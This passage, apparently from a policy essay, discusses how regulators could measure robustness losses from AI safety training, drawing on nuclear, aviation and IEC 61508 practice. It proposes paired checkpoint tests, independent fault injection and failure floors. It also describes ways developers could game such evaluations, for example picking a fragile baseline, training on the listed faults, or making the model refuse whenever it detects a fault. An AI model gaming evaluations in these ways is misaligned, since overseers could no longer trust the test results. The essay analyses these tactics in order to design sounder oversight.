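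An incident report would also come too late to prevent the harm it describes, and a developer without matched checkpoints could not tell whether safety training had contributed to that harm.

### How other industries show regulators their redundancy

Nuclear regulators use the single-failure criterion. Under US design rules, the systems that protect a reactor must still work if any one component fails. In its safety analysis, a licence applicant assumes that each component fails in turn and shows that the remaining ones can still, for example, cool the core. The regulator can then check the spare capacity on paper before any component fails.

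To apply this criterion to a language model, a regulator would have to define a component and a safety function. If each attention head is a component and refusing harmful requests is the function, the test is feasible. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, so disabling each one in turn while the model answers 50 harmful requests means generating 51,200 answers. Testing every pair of heads would take about 26 million. The single-head test might also be too easy, because a model could pass it and still stop refusing when 50 heads fail. Rounding disturbs nearly all the heads at once, which makes it a common cause. For this reason, nuclear regulators don't rely on the criterion alone. They also require several layers of defence and an explicit analysis of uncertainty (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*).

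Aviation regulators set the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity. For large aircraft, the US target is below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure and $10^{-7}$ for the next most serious class. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Manufacturers support their figures with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. If two control channels fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is $10^{-10}$, which meets the target for a catastrophic failure. If just 1% of those failures have a shared cause, the probability rises to about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times too high. The manufacturer must therefore show the regulator why the channels will not fail together.

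A similar target for a trained model would need known fault rates, agreed classes of failure and behaviour that stays stable after testing. Navaie argues that alignment research lacks all three. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy and proposes requiring stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sets no failure probability because nobody can measure such low failure rates in a program. It instead requires stricter development and testing where a failure would do more harm. Under the Digital Omnibus, EU aviation rules on AI safety components must now take the AI Act's robustness requirements into account.

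IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment in factories and other industrial sites, states redundancy as a number. A system with a hardware fault tolerance of $N$ still performs its safety function after $N$ faults but could lose it after $N+1$. Two valves that can each shut off a gas line alone have a fault tolerance of 1. How much tolerance a component needs depends on how demanding the application is and on its safe failure fraction:

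$$\text{SFF} = \frac{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_S$ is the rate of failures that leave the equipment in a safe state, $\lambda_{DD}$ the rate of dangerous failures that its self-checks detect, and $\lambda_{DU}$ the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. The standard has four safety integrity levels, of which 4 is the strictest. Under its usual method, a complex component with a safe failure fraction between 60% and 90% can reach level 1 with no fault tolerance, level 2 with a tolerance of one fault and level 3 with a tolerance of two.

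The safe failure fraction may be more useful for language models than the fault tolerance. If rounding causes 100 extra failures, of which 70 are error messages or unnecessary refusals and 30 are confident wrong answers, the model's equivalent fraction is 70%. Safety training might raise this fraction even if it made failures more common. The loss of robustness would then do less harm than one would expect from the number of failures alone. But a refusal is safe only if the user has another way to get the job done.

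The fault tolerance number is harder to apply to a trained model. IEC 61508 uses it for random hardware faults, whereas many of a model's mistakes are systematic, like software bugs, and every copy repeats them. The number could describe the chips that run a model, or separate safeguards around it if someone showed that the safeguards fail independently. Applying it inside the network would require a list of faults and proof that a backup still works on the inputs that matter, because the best substitute for an attention head can change from one input to the next.

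Standards bodies have been cautious about AI in safety equipment. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at its three higher safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A large language model does not belong in the first class. The report also describes protections outside the AI component, such as a conventional program that supervises it and can take over.

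### Publishing paired tests

A regulator could give developers a common list of faults, such as 4-bit weights, garbled documents and missing tool results, and require them to publish scores for two matched checkpoints with and without each fault. If $A$ is a checkpoint's score when undisturbed and $A^f$ its score under fault $f$, the extra loss in the safety-trained version is

$$E_f = (A_{\text{safe}} - A_{\text{safe}}^f) - (A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{plain}}^f)$$

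Only the developer holds both checkpoints of a closed model, and even a developer with a helpful-only version may not have a properly matched one. Testing both checkpoints on 10,000 tasks under each of eight faults and an undisturbed condition would take 180,000 runs. At an invented price of 50 cents a run, the tests would cost $90,000, and at $20 a run for long agent tasks, they would cost $3.6 million. Training a matched copy from scratch could cost more than the tests, so a regulator might accept the nearest existing version if the developer explained how it differed.

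The easiest way to game this test is to choose a fragile comparison model. In the invented example, comparing the safety-trained version with one whose score fell from 80 to 66 would cut the reported extra loss from 11 points to 1, although the product would be no more robust. Publishing all four scores would at least show that both versions were fragile. A developer could also train its model on the listed faults. That would be welcome if the model learned to tolerate other faults too, but otherwise its results would be misleading. The regulator could check by also testing a few secret faults and changing them each year.

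### Independent fault injection

Outside evaluators could run the tests instead. The developer would still hold the checkpoints, but the Code already gives evaluators some of the access they would need. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must give them adequate access for assessing systemic risk, which can include access to a model's internal activity and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Fault injection also requires permission to change that activity, because evaluators would need to disable attention heads as well as observe them. The Code allows evaluators to work on the company's premises or hardware, which would reduce the risk of someone stealing a version that lacks safety training.

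This option would cost more than self-reporting because it adds specialist staff, security and the developer's time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development and recommends reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for certain models. Fault injection could be divided the same way, with simple rounding tests for many models and tests that damage a model's internals for only a few. In a survey of experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62% to 87% agreed, depending on the type of risk, that independent audits before release would reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The experts were judging audits in general, not fault injection.

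An independent check would also be unusual in this field. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person assessed it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%.

A developer could game outside tests by choosing a sympathetic evaluator, allowing too little time, or supplying a different version from the one customers use. The Code requires evaluators to be financially independent. For the post-release testing it provides for, a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to go further, with independent audits by state-licensed auditors. In the EU, the amended AI Act lets the AI Office order access to AI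 systems under its supervision and appoint outside experts, which would help it check that the tested version is the one in use.

### A minimum margin for critical uses

For uses such as medical devices, a regulator could make a limit on failures a legal requirement, such as the earlier example of 2% with rounded weights. Checking compliance requires only the finished model. A hospital supplier could test an open-weight model itself, but would need the developer's help with a closed one. The test would not show whether safety training had reduced the margin. Patients don't need to know that, but the developer would need to know it to restore the margin cheaply.

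Testing against a floor would cost about half as much as paired testing because it covers only one checkpoint. Providers whose systems fail would face a larger cost, since they would have to add a safeguard, pay for more precise weights or withdraw the product. A strict floor could also keep a system out of a hospital even if the overworked clinicians there make more mistakes than the system would.

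A developer could pass the test by making the model refuse whenever it detected a fault, so the rule would also have to limit unnecessary refusals. If the rule set a minimum number of disabled heads that the model must tolerate, the developer could add near-copies of the important heads. The model would then pass the test, but the copies would fail together under rounding. Limiting how many tasks the model may fail under several kinds of fault would make this harder. A provider could also describe a critical use as merely administrative, so the regulator would have to check how providers classify uses.

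### Should anyone count these costs?

Leaving out hidden losses can make the more expensive training method look cheaper. Suppose two methods make a model equally safe. The first costs $5,000 a month in lost ordinary performance and $18,000 a month in hidden losses. The second costs $12,000 a month in lost ordinary performance and has no hidden losses. A company that counts only the visible tax will choose the first, although it costs $11,000 a month more in total. Its customers would also have a weaker system than they would expect from its scores, and they might rely on it where a failure is hard to correct.

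The opposing worry is that companies and politicians will use the figure to argue for less safety training. The losses from safety training would be easier to measure than the benefits, because a developer can quickly count failed tasks but may never know which disasters its refusals prevented. Many people in the debate also already think safety rules are too expensive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus changed little except the deadlines.

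That worry justifies care in how companies report the figure, but it is a weak reason not to measure it. A regulator could require them to publish the rate of harmful answers under the same faults, so that readers could see the protection alongside the loss of robustness. It could also have them compare several methods of safety training at the same level of safety, so that the alternative to a method with a large loss is one with a smaller loss rather than an unsafe model. The Code already encourages this kind of comparison by asking developers to look for methods that reduce a risk while preserving useful abilities. Some results might favour safety training, as when extra training made Llama's refusals more tolerant of rounding.

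A more basic objection is that there is too little evidence of the effect to regulate it. No published study has isolated the effect of safety training on self-repair, and the closest test of general abilities under rounding and noise found no consistent loss. Regulators could make companies run an immature test for a problem that may not exist, while the standards for ordinary robustness are still unfinished. The Code's precautionary principle doesn't settle this, because it could justify caution about a hidden loss or about anything that might discourage safety training.

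Outsiders can test open models, and should do so first because it needs no new law. But only the developers have the checkpoints of the leading closed models, so finding hidden robustness losses in those models would require disclosure. Voluntary publication would probably give a biased picture, since a company with a large loss has the least reason to report it. Compulsory results would also need careful interpretation. If ten companies each tested eight faults and safety training had no effect, about four of the 80 comparisons would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance.

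The objection is much stronger against a minimum self-repair margin than against disclosure. Such a minimum could force companies to redesign models to protect a property that may have little to do with how often they fail. The case for a limit on the finished system's failures doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because a fragile medical device is dangerous whatever made it fragile. A regulator could require the largest developers to publish paired-test results for two years, and let the rule lapse unless the pooled results showed a loss large enough to matter.
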